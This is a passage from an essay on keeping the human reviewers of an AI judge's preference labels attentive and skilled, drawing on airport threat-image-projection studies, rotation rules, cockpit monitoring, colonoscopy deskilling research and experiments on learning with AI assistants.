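5. After catching a fictional threat, the screener inspects the same bag again without it. If the alarm was for something else, staff search the bag.

The software records each hit and miss. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

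Many airports use a different version of the test for luggage that goes in the hold. The screeners who check this luggage often work out of sight of the passengers, so the software can show them a complete image of a bag that doesn't exist. Some of the invented bags are harmless, so the airport can also measure how often a screener raises a false alarm.

A developer could copy either version, by reversing the judge's verdict on a real comparison or by inserting a complete comparison whose answer experienced labellers have already settled. Reversing verdicts takes little work, but where the judge was wrong, the reversal would make the label correct. The software would then show a missed-error message to a supervisor who had rightly accepted the label. Reversing a verdict between two equally good answers doesn't create an error either. Someone should therefore check each comparison before the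 developer reverses its verdict.

### Whether the scores measure skill

*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) examined whether screeners who score well on some days also score well on others. The study followed 333 cabin baggage screeners for seven months and compared each person's hit rate on even and odd dates. The correlation was 0.19 for one month of data and only 0.33 for all seven. Among 74 hold baggage screeners, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

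The cabin screeners caught nearly all the fictional threats, so their scores were too close together to rank them. Their library was easier than the hold screeners' library of prepared images. Each fictional threat they saw also appeared in a different real bag, so luck affected every test. Hofer and Schwaninger recommended pooling data over long periods and using a large library that represents the threats screeners need to find.

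They also warned that a hit rate mixes skill with willingness to object. A screener who stops many bags will catch more threats without being any better at recognising them. Some cabin screeners never raised an alarm on a bag without a fictional threat, while one did so on 19% of such bags. Some of those alarms were for real prohibited items, so the system could not measure the actual false alarm rate.

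A much larger study gives a clearer idea of how many tests an individual score requires. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million fictional threats that 728 screeners at one European airport met over four years. They measured reliability, the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. It rises with the number of tests according to the Spearman-Brown formula, where r is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times longer the new test is:

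new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

About 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. A score with consequences for the individual should reach at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 threats. Reaching 0.9 took 481. The tests also became less informative as scores improved. A reliability of 0.7 took 93 threats in the first half-year but 189 in the last, because by then most screeners were catching nearly everything. The data don't show whether they had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images.

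TIP scores predicted how well screeners detected real objects. The airport sent people through security with hidden weapons and mock bombs, and Buser and colleagues matched 1,184 of these covert tests to the screeners' TIP scores. Screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught 79% of the real objects, a smaller share than they caught of the fictional ones. TIP scores can therefore help rank screeners, but they overstate how well screeners detect real objects.

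Unrealistic fake threats may explain part of that gap. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), a rating study, found visible flaws in 24% of TIP images. Some bombs seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, and others lay at odd angles among neatly packed items. Flaws were more common when the software projected a threat onto loose items in a tray (45%) than into a bag (7%).

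The same team then had 83 screeners inspect images from the rating study to measure how much the flaws helped them (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*). Threats at odd angles were easier to find, but threats that passed through other objects were not. The team estimated that without the odd angles the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. The flaws therefore distort the score only a little, and most of the gap between fictional and real threats must have other causes.

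### Whether seeding makes people better

It is harder to show that TIP improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with TIP found more threats than airports without it, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt a new system early may differ in other ways, such as how they train staff or limit time at the screen, and the authorities keep most of the performance data secret. The study of covert tests doesn't show whether TIP improves detection either, because every screener in it worked with TIP.

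In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases among the images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Test cases may still be useful, but a developer should compare seeding with the simpler option of a second reviewer.

The experiment most relevant to people who check a machine's advice is by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008). In it, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had met wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others, although they still did not check everything they should have. The experiment was small, and more checking does not always catch more errors. But it supports showing new supervisors the judge's mistakes before they start work, an easy form of seeding that adds no false labels to the real data.

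### An experiment on a labelling platform

The evidence closest to AI feedback comes from people whose labels trained an AI model. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on DiagnosUs, where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 annotators had to identify blasts, which are cancerous, in images of white blood cells. For every annotator, blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels.

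A third of the images each annotator saw were known-answer items. Annotators learned the correct answer after each of these, and only these counted towards the prizes. For half the annotators, 20% of the known-answer items were blasts, the same share as in the real work, and for the other half, 50% were. Within each half, some annotators answered yes or no, and others moved a slider to show how likely the cell was to be a blast.

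When 20% of the known-answer items were blasts, individual annotators missed around 35% to 40% of the blasts in the real work and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the normal cells. When half were blasts, they missed fewer and wrongly flagged more, which brought the two error rates much closer together. A lower criterion for flagging a cell would produce this shift, which happened even though the real work had not changed.

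The team combined nine judgements per image and trained neural networks on the results. The networks showed the same effect. Those trained on labels from the 50% groups missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms than those trained on labels from the 20% groups. In the 20% group that answered yes or no, the combined labels missed 28% of blasts and the networks trained on them missed 24%, so training removed only a little of the bias.

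The sliders allowed another correction. The team adjusted each stated probability p to a new value f with the formula

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

and chose α and β to fit the known-answer items. If α is 1 and β is 1.2, for example, a stated probability of 30% becomes 59%, and an image that people had leaned towards calling normal now counts as a blast. Fitting the formula to each annotator separately backfired in the 20% group, where the individual miss rate rose to nearly 60%. Fitting it again to the combined judgements brought misses down to about 9% with only 3% false alarms. Epping and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of known-answer items each person saw, which is the same difficulty that airports have with individual scores.

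A developer could therefore ask supervisors how likely a label is to be wrong, then set the threshold for a recheck. The developer could then adjust the threshold whenever the harm from a missed error changes, without changing supervisors' expectations.

Epping and colleagues also reanalysed earlier experiments with students, which show why extra reviewers may not help. When only 10% of the cells were blasts, students missed 51% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each of three reviewers independently catches 40% of errors, a majority of them will catch only

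0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35%

A majority vote helps only if the typical reviewer is right more often than wrong, and reviewers can fall below that point when errors are rare. Sending an item to an adjudicator when any one reviewer objects would avoid this problem.

The experiment has several limits. Its annotators judged images from scratch without seeing an AI verdict, and the 20% share of blasts is far from 2%. The more balanced known-answer items raised the share of blasts in everything an annotator saw from 20% to 30%, but they also changed the feedback and how people could win prizes, so any of these could have caused the shift. The platform assigned its users to conditions at random, but they chose whether to enter a contest, and the analysis left out anyone who completed fewer than 200 images. Epping and one other author list an affiliation with Centaur Labs, the company behind DiagnosUs.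 A replication by people without a stake in the platform would be welcome, though the affiliation is no reason to dismiss the results.

### Seeding the example pipeline

Suppose the ten supervisors review 2,000 routine items with the judge's verdicts on screen, and the developer wants errors to make up 10% of what they see instead of 2%. If n is the number of seeded errors, then

(40 + n) / (2,000 + n) = 0.10

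which gives about 178. Each supervisor would review 218 items instead of 200. (Disputed items, 30% of which are wrong in the example, do not need seeding to make errors common.)

If the seeded errors lowered the supervisors' criterion from 1 to 0.5, they would catch 28 of the 40 real errors instead of 20. They would also wrongly flag 86 more correct labels, which an adjudicator would have to check. The size of that shift is an assumption, but it shows how inefficient seeding could be. The team would make 264 extra judgements, 178 on seeded items and 86 in adjudication, to correct eight more labels. The same number of judgements on disputed items would correct about 79.

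The case for seeding therefore has to rest mainly on what it reveals about the supervisors. If they catch 70% of the seeded errors, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 178) ≈ 7 percentage points

for the team as a whole. That is precise enough to tell an attentive team from one that approves whatever it sees, and a developer who knows the team's hit rate can better interpret the errors it reports, though blind labels on a random quota remain the sounder way to estimate how often the judge is wrong. For a single supervisor with about 18 seeded errors, the margin is 21 points. Even if all ten were equally good, the best and worst would typically differ by about six errors out of 18. If supervisors differ about as much as screeners do, the Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of one round's individual scores at roughly 0.3. It would take about six rounds to reach 0.7 and twelve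 to reach 0.8.

The measured hit rate also applies only while the seeding continues. People who see an error in every tenth item will probably be more suspicious than those who see one in fifty, so a hit rate of 70% may fall once the seeded errors stop. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of known-answer items, one that matches the real work for measuring performance and one with more targets for changing it. To measure performance alone, a developer could add 50 seeded errors per round. Errors would then make up about 4% of what supervisors see, and four rounds combined would give the team's hit rate a margin of error of about six percentage points.

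A burst could serve the other purpose. Supervisors could do the practice sessions with adjudicated pairs just before a period of review, with wrong verdicts on half the pairs and feedback after each. Showing the team 178 errors this way would take 356 items, twice as many as scattering them would, but the items would stay out of the production data and nobody would feel tricked. However, supervisors would know when a burst was on, so their scores would be a poor measure of how carefully they read during ordinary review.

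### Choosing and handling the seeded errors

The most avoidable risk is that a false label enters the training data. If supervisors miss 30% of the 178 seeded errors, 53 wrong labels pass review in every round. These would add few errors to the judge's own, but the reward model could learn the pattern if most of them were of one kind. The software should store the correct answers separately and remove every seeded item after review, whatever the supervisor decided. The airport system does something similar when it removes the fictional bomb and shows the bag again. The developer should also keep seeded items away from the AI judge, which might otherwise learn from them.

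The most realistic seeded errors are mistakes that the judge made and an adjudicator later confirmed, but these are scarce. With 500 blind labels on routine items per round, the team would find about nine, so collecting 178 would take some 20 rounds. The developer would have to manufacture most of the rest, and supervisors can sometimes recognise manufactured errors. If the judge normally explains its verdict, a reversed verdict above the original explanation is easy to spot because the two contradict each other. An AI could write a new explanation that defends the wrong answer, and a few supervisors could then try to pick the fakes out of a mixed batch. If they succeed more often than chance, the rest of the team will learn to do so too. Supervisors can also recognise repeated items, so the developer should retire them after a few uses, starting with those that nearly everyone catches.

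Nobody can seed a kind of error they haven't thought of. Varied errors are better than many copies of one, but they still reflect the developer's idea of what goes wrong, and the experiments with letters suggest that any benefit may not extend to other kinds of error. Seeding also won't do much for errors that people lack the knowledge to recognise. In the review of emissions tables by Beck and colleagues, people missed most of the errors that depended on specialist rules, even though wrong figures were common.

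A message after each seeded error ensures that the supervisor has seen the error, which seems to help a little. But Buser and colleagues report a warning from airports that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they see a message that it contains no fictional threat. When a supervisor flags a real item, the message should therefore state that the item has gone to an adjudicator, without suggesting that the test is over.

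Bainbridge objected to making a machine fail on purpose because she thought operators would stop trusting it. Seeded errors avoid part of that problem if supervisors know in advance that they exist and learn right after each one that the developer, not the judge, made the mistake. The errors could still damage supervisors' trust in their employer. As with practice scores, supervisors may resent a test that decides who keeps a job, and after one round a ranking of the ten supervisors would mostly reflect luck.

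## The case for rotating roles

Seeded errors can show that a supervisor has stopped paying attention, but they do less to prevent it. Rotation is meant to prevent it and takes two forms. Short rotation ends a spell of checking before attention falls. Long rotation moves people between labelling, auditing, settling disputes and writing principles, so that they keep a working knowledge of the whole pipeline. Researchers have measured the effect of spell length at airports, while the argument for long rotation depends more on custom and reasoning.

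### The 20-minute rule

Under European Union rules, people who screen cabin baggage normally review X-ray images for at most 20 minutes at a time, then stay off the task for at least ten. Screeners spend that time on a break or on another job, such as searching bags by hand. *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, quotes the text of the rule.

The limit probably comes from laboratory studies of vigilance, according to Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), which relies on an airport security expert for this history. Buser adds that little was known about how screeners' performance changes over time. In a typical vigilance study, people watch a display for a simple signal and often do worse after 15 to 20 minutes. They can miss the signal if they look away for a moment.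 By contrast, an X-ray image stays on the screen while the screener examines it, and each image requires a decision. Preference labeling is similar in both respects, so vigilance studies may be a poor guide to how long a supervisor can work.

### Spells of up to an hour

Buser and two colleagues had 71 professional screeners inspect images of bags in a laboratory for an hour on two occasions. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Neither group got worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, and both improved slightly after the first 20 minutes (partial eta squared, the share of otherwise unexplained variation linked to time, was 0.05). Breaks made no significant difference to detection, but the group without them reported more distress (1.7 against 1.4 on a five-point scale). CASRA cautions that the screeners knew they were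 being tested, and that working for one such hour is different from working for several a day over months.

People may object less often over time even when their ability doesn't decline. In *Temporal effects in a security inspection task*, Ghylin, Drury and colleagues (2007) followed certified screeners for four hours or 1,000 images. Detections and false alarms were both lower in the fourth hour than in the first, while sensitivity stayed the same. The screeners had come to require stronger evidence before reporting a target, as people do when targets are rare.

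In a four-month trial at an international airport, reported in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) let 22 screeners check real baggage for up to 60 minutes at a time while 19 others kept to about 20. Screeners in the long-spell group caught an average of 85.5% of the projected threats that airports use for testing, compared with 85.7% in the other group. With groups this small, the trial could have missed a real difference of four percentage points. Within the long-spell group, the odds of catching a threat fell by about 7% for each standard deviation of extra time, a decline too small to distinguish from zero.

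The trial provides limited support for hour-long spells because the long spells averaged 35 minutes and screeners could stop when they felt tired. They did so in at least 129 of 1,170 sessions, so the data for later minutes came disproportionately from screeners who still felt able to continue.

### Workload and time together

Time on task matters more when the work is fast. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) examined airport data on spells of up to 30 minutes and found no overall decline. As Buser and colleagues report, however, the hit rate of screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so their miss rate more than doubled, from 6% to 13%. In the four-month trial too, the hit rate fell over time only when the workload was high, as it was for about 15% of images.

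In *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) analysed 642,035 projected threats that 1,482 screeners saw over two years, in sessions of 5 to 25 minutes. This was enough data to detect much smaller effects. The hit rate fell as a session went on, and fell faster under a heavy workload. Each extra standard deviation of time lowered the odds of a hit by 2.6%, or roughly one percentage point over 20 minutes. Working in a quiet room away from passengers raised the hit rate by about as much.

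Differences between people were far larger. Under the team's statistical model, a screener one standard deviation above average would catch about 92% of the projected threats, and a screener one standard deviation below average would catch about 80%. Developers who want supervisors to miss fewer errors may gain more from choosing and training them well than from timing their spells precisely.

Both teams favour an explanation that the psychologist Rubinstein proposed in 2020. People who have worked for a long time save effort by looking more briefly, so they raise fewer objections. In the four-month trial, screeners became faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a spell went on. A developer could therefore track how long supervisors spend on each item and end a block early if the time drops sharply, though some of the speed-up may come from practice.

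Buser and colleagues suggest that airports consider spells of 30 to 40 minutes. The example pipeline's adaptive rule, which follows half an hour of review with ten minutes of blind labelling, already stays within that range. Shortening the blocks while raising the daily target from 200 items to 400 would be a mistake, because the airport evidence suggests that workload is the bigger danger.

### Moving people between jobs

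The argument for long rotation starts from Bainbridge's point that people understand a process by acting on it. Someone who only settles disputes sees mostly hard cases and may forget what ordinary answers look like, while someone who only writes principles may not notice how the AI judge misreads them. A turn at labelling would show both of them what they are missing and give them hands-on practice.

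Aviation has a custom worth copying, in which airline pilots usually take turns flying and monitoring, and each must be able to do both. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), which is guidance, not regulation, recommends that one pilot fly and the other monitor at all times. To exchange roles, one pilot assigns the role aloud, the other accepts it aloud, and they briefly review the state of the aircraft. A pilot who returns from a break also gets a briefing. The monitoring pilot has the authority to intervene, and in one of the FAA's examples takes control if the other fails to respond to two successive warnings.

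These are sensible procedures, but the guidance includes no measurements of whether exchanging roles preserves skill or reduces errors. Many control rooms and air traffic units also move staff between positions, but the practice can last simply because it makes rosters easier to fill.

Fifteen screeners in the four-month trial said, on average, that the ideal spell was 32 minutes and that it was hard to continue after 39. Buser argues that variety and autonomy can make the job more satisfying, and wants airports to study what rotation contributes. Satisfied supervisors may stay longer, which would help a developer. But in the laboratory experiment, people without breaks felt worse and detected just as much, so a survey can't replace measuring the miss rate.

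### A schedule for ten supervisors

Suppose each round in the example pipeline takes two days. On the first day, each of the ten supervisors labels 50 routine items blind and reviews 150 disputed items, as before. On the second day, they follow up on the results.

The amount of follow-up depends on how well they review. Suppose that on disputed items they miss 30% of the judge's wrong verdicts and wrongly overturn 10% of its correct ones. Of 1,500 verdicts, 450 are wrong, so the team would overturn

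0.70 × 450 + 0.10 × 1,050 = 420

The blind labels would add about 58 disagreements, bringing the total to 478. If a careful decision takes four minutes, one person can settle 105 in a seven-hour day, so the job needs five people.

| Job on the second day | People | Work in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Settling disagreements | 5 | 478 items on which a supervisor and the judge differ |
| Auditing | 3 | 315 disputed items on which a supervisor accepted the verdict |
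| Revising principles | 2 | Rewriting principles behind repeated errors and testing the new wording |

The auditors review items on which the supervisor and the judge agree, because nobody else does. Under these assumptions, supervisors accept 1,080 of the disputed verdicts, and 135 of those are wrong. A random sample of 315 of the accepted verdicts would contain about 39 wrong ones, enough to show the developer that supervisors are letting many errors through.

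The ten places could be arranged in a ring, with everyone moving one place after each round. Over ten rounds, each person would spend five settling disagreements, three auditing and two revising principles. Only one person in each job would be new in any round, so someone who already knew the work could brief the newcomer on unresolved disputes and any principle being tested. All ten would continue to label on the first day, whatever job they had on the second.

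### Who checks whose labels

Supervisors can rotate freely between labelling and auditing and still keep the two jobs separate, as long as nobody audits an item they have already labelled. Pilots do the same in the cockpit. A pilot may fly one leg and monitor the next, but a colleague always monitors whoever is flying.

If the software assigned the 478 disagreements at random among the five people settling them, about 48 would go back to the supervisor who had created them. The software therefore has to record everyone who has worked on an item and send it to somebody else, who should decide blind, as in any recheck. Each supervisor's items should go to several colleagues, since two people who always check each other have a reason to be lenient.

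Rotation can also lead people to audit their own work in a less obvious way. In the ring, a supervisor who has just revised a principle moves on to settling disagreements, some of which will concern that principle. Because the supervisor knows what the wording was meant to convey, they may not notice that it is unclear. Disagreements about that principle should go to the other four people for the next few rounds.

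None of this helps if all ten team members share a mistake, which is a real risk when they train one another. Having an outsider label a few of the audited items each round would give some protection.

### What rotation costs

The first drawback of rotation is lost time. Buser notes that screeners in remote rooms lose working time walking to and from the checkpoint. Supervisors can change tasks at their desks, but they still need a moment to refocus. The adaptive rule involves 19 switches a day, and if each one takes two minutes, a supervisor loses 38 minutes, or 9% of the day. Blocks twice as long would cut the loss to about 4%, but each period of review would then last around an hour, at the limit of what the airport studies cover.

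Long rotation also takes specialists away from the work they do best. If a specialist errs on 5% of disagreements and the average supervisor on 10%, sharing the 478 decisions across the team could produce up to 24 more wrong decisions per round. The large differences between screeners suggest that this objection is serious, but it is hard to act on because individual scores from seeded errors would take about twelve rounds to become reliable. Subject knowledge is easier to establish, so a supervisor who can program could handle code in every job. A newcomer could wait to settle disagreements until they had done well on adjudicated practice pairs.

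Another difficulty is that supervisors apply different standards. If strict people replaced lenient ones, the judge's measured error rate would rise even though the judge had not changed. The ring limits this by replacing, in each round, only one of the five people who settle disagreements. Together the five also have time for 47 more items, so the software could give each of them the same nine and compare their answers. Nine items are too few to show much about a person's standards, but after four or five rounds anyone with unusual standards should stand out. A fixed team would have its own standards too, and with nobody new to disagree, the developer might never discover them.

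The schedule works poorly for contract workers who leave quickly. If one worker in ten leaves each round, only about 35% of those who join will complete a full cycle of ten rounds, compared with 82% if one in fifty leaves. A replacement who took over the empty place might have to revise principles before having labelled anything. Where turnover is high, the developer could limit contractors to labelling and to short rotation within the day, which helps even those who don't stay long, and rotate longer-serving staff through the other jobs. Those staff would still have to label on the first day of each round, because otherwise people who no longer label would be revising the principles.

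## Whether findings from cockpits and checkpoints apply to judging AI feedback

A sceptic could accept the measurements from cockpits and airports but doubt that they apply to preference labels. People who judge text have more time than pilots, and sometimes there is no right answer.

### How the jobs differ

Pilots must be able to act correctly, at once and alone, because they may have only seconds to take over when automation fails. This ability hardly matters for people who supervise AI feedback. A supervisor who is unsure about a label can look something up, ask a colleague or leave the item until tomorrow. A missed error affects one label among 100,000, and the developer can still remove that label at any time before training.

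A baggage screener looks for something that is either in the bag or not, but a person supervising AI feedback often has to work out first what would count as a mistake. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that review AI-written text, calls this step triage. The reviewer decides whether a passage is a fact, an inference, an opinion, a story or a calculation, and therefore whether to check that it is true, plausible, justified, coherent or correct. For some pairs of responses, reasonable people want different answers, so there is no error to miss. Hit rates and seeded errors therefore make sense only where one label is wrong.

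Another objection is political. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. He argued that people cannot do what these policies ask, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems. An agency can buy a poor algorithm, assign an official to oversee it and blame the official when something goes wrong.

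A developer could use supervisors in the same way. Saying that people review the AI's labels sounds reassuring even if those people never catch an error, and a programme of practice and rotation would make it sound even more reassuring. Supervisors may also have a reason to go along with this. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that an expert who wrongly overrules an AI has to defend that decision, so agreeing can seem less risky.

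Green's argument is strongest against oversight that nobody has tested. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do it. The hit rate on seeded errors and the judge's error rate, estimated from blind labels, are roughly that kind of evidence, as long as the developer doesn't keep them secret. Practice sessions and rotation produce no such figures, so a developer could more easily adopt them for show.

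### When the judge is better than its supervisors

The most serious objection is that if the AI judge is better than the people checking it, practice may preserve skills that are no longer enough to catch its errors.

Part of this problem is arithmetic. Suppose a supervisor's objection automatically reverses the label. That improves the data only if

judge's error rate × hit rate > (1 − judge's error rate) × false alarm rate

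When the judge is wrong on 2% of items, a supervisor's hit rate has to be more than 49 times their false alarm rate for the team to correct more labels than it spoils. A supervisor who catches 70% of the errors would have to flag fewer than 1.4% of the correct labels. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the team would correct 28 labels in 2,000 and spoil 196. Even supervisors who are good at the job can therefore make the data worse, unless someone rechecks their objections.

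Rechecking doesn't help if nobody can recognise the errors. Two supervisors could each label 90% of items correctly but differ in how many of the judge's errors they catch. Suppose Anna's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, so she catches 90% of its errors. Ben catches none, because he mislabels every item the judge does, along with some others. Practice could keep both supervisors at 90% accuracy without helping Ben catch any of the judge's errors.

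No published study appears to have measured how many supervisors of AI feedback resemble Ben. The danger is probably greatest with long proofs and large programs, and smallest where a supervisor can run the code or look up a date. A developer can find out how many of its supervisors resemble Ben by testing them on errors the judge really made, although the test misses errors that the adjudicators can't recognise either.

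Naito argues that supervision still matters when an AI errs less than people do, because in high-stakes fields the number of failures is what counts, and that number rises if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. If the judge's error rate halved to 1% while its workload tripled to 300,000 comparisons, wrong labels would rise from 2,000 to 3,000. The argument is weaker for training data, because a reward model is affected more by the proportion and pattern of wrong labels than by their number. Naito also limits his analysis to fields such as patent examination, where outsiders decide how much work arrives, whereas a developer chooses how many comparisons to make. Tucker makes the more relevant point that a biased AI without supervision could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

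### Doctors who use AI on some days

Lapses of attention and skill happen in unhurried judgement as well as in work that requires fast reactions or spotting objects, which makes the sceptics' case much weaker. Patent examiners, like supervisors, read long texts at a desk. Naito cites evidence that when a promotion gives examiners fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

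The best-known evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

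Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. The clinics' workload nearly doubled, from 795 examinations to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the UK's Science Media Centre that tired or hurried doctors may have found less. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have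 changed their habits.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. They had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't adjust for it. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after).

On days when the AI was active, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%, though the adjusted difference was not significant. Doctors who had come to rely on the AI might do worse even with its help, but a heavier workload would also lower detection on both kinds of day. Budzyń and colleagues called for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works under both conditions in a random order. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study with direct evidence of lost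 clinical skill.

A Norwegian trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. For less experienced doctors the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but after adjustment there was no sign of a change.

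This is reassuring about large effects but provides little evidence about small ones. By the standard formula, a trial needs nearly 1,400 examinations per phase for an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%. The less experienced doctors did only 476 in the last phase. They were also still learning, since their last phase came on average 17 months after their first. The same difficulty affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls it a reassuring signal.

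Pedersen and colleagues suggest one way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegians had given it up altogether, so the harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Supervisors who review the judge's verdicts and label blind on the same day are in the same position as the Polish doctors. If the harm is a passing habit of looking less carefully, handing work back to these supervisors should help them more than monthly practice.

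### Programmers and students who learn with AI

Randomised experiments give better evidence of cause, but most are about learning a skill rather than losing one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

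The group that used AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz than the group that worked without it. That is 15% of the available marks, although the paper gives 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, and finding errors is a supervisor's job. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people who worked without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

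How people used the AI seemed to matter. The four who handed all the coding to it averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so better learners may have been more likely to ask conceptual questions. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, notes that the quiz covered ideas people had used only minutes earlier. So the experiment can't show what programmers would remember months later, and nobody in it lost a skill they already had.

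Larger trials since then have found effects in the same direction, but smaller. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, which was then removed without warning. On the next three problems, the AI group got 57% right and the others 74%. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants could pass that test with the AI's help. The second experiment screened people with a test beforehand instead, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

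Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, and the comparison group had just done a dozen problems by hand, so the result may show the benefit of practice as much as any harm from AI. Either explanation supports having new supervisors label by hand. In the second experiment, participants who said they used the AI mainly to get answers, and so most resembled an inattentive supervisor, solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. But again, participants had chosen how to use the AI.

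Other recent studies are mixed:

- In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, against 48% of those who had used it. On one task the students without AI also worked nearly twice as long, which may explain part of the difference.
- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, against 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker solvers may have been the ones who asked.
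- In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), programmers understood code equally well with and without AI, scoring 3.22 and 3.23 out of 4. With scores so near the maximum, the quiz could have missed a difference.

AI assistance seems most likely to weaken unaided performance when it replaces a person's own thinking, as it does when a supervisor accepts the AI's verdicts without reading the answers. These studies don't show that it always has this effect.

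### Factual, safety and taste judgements

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested any of the five remedies on people who check an AI judge. Dietz's nugget tool is still untested, and the annotators in the field experiment with medical images never saw an AI's verdict. Each remedy therefore depends on an assumption that has not been tested directly and may hold for some kinds of judgement but not others.

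| Remedy | What must be true | Factual | Safety | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling by hand | Unaided judgement catches the judge's errors and fades without use | Often | Often | Doubtful |
| Random quota | Blind labels, once rechecked, are a sound standard | Yes, if people can check the facts | Yes, but few grave errors turn up | Only for averages |
| Graded and adaptive automation | Supervisors miss errors they could have recognised | For slips, not specialist rules | In part | Probably |
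| Seeded errors | Someone knows which label is wrong | Yes | For clear breaches | Rarely |
| Rotation | Long spells or narrow jobs make people worse | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |

Checking facts mostly means knowing what to investigate and then doing it, which resembles the cognitive skills that pilots lost. For safety labels, people apply a written policy to a particular case, and they can forget the policy or miss a revision. Taste is different because someone who hasn't labelled for months still knows which of two birthday poems they prefer. They may get worse at guessing what other users would like, but that skill is hard to test or train without an answer key.

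The random quota carries over best, because sampling works the same way for AI feedback as for luggage. On matters of taste, though, the developer can't count disagreements as errors. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first answer in every pair and the judge always chooses it. A single supervisor would disagree with the judge 40% of the time, and even the majority vote of nine supervisors would disagree 27% of the time, although the judge always chooses the answer most people prefer. The blind labels can still show whether the judge favours, say, flattering answers more often than people do.

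Results from Singh and colleagues suggest that such comparisons are worth making. Their three annotators' average scores for overall user experience, the measure nearest to taste, typically differed by about 15%, only slightly more than the 11% for whether the agent got key details right. Yet the first annotator's averages were only about half the AI judges'. People can evidently agree on something that looks subjective while an AI judge scores it differently. These figures should be read with caution because they are again only averages, and one annotator's retail scores are identical in all three set-ups.

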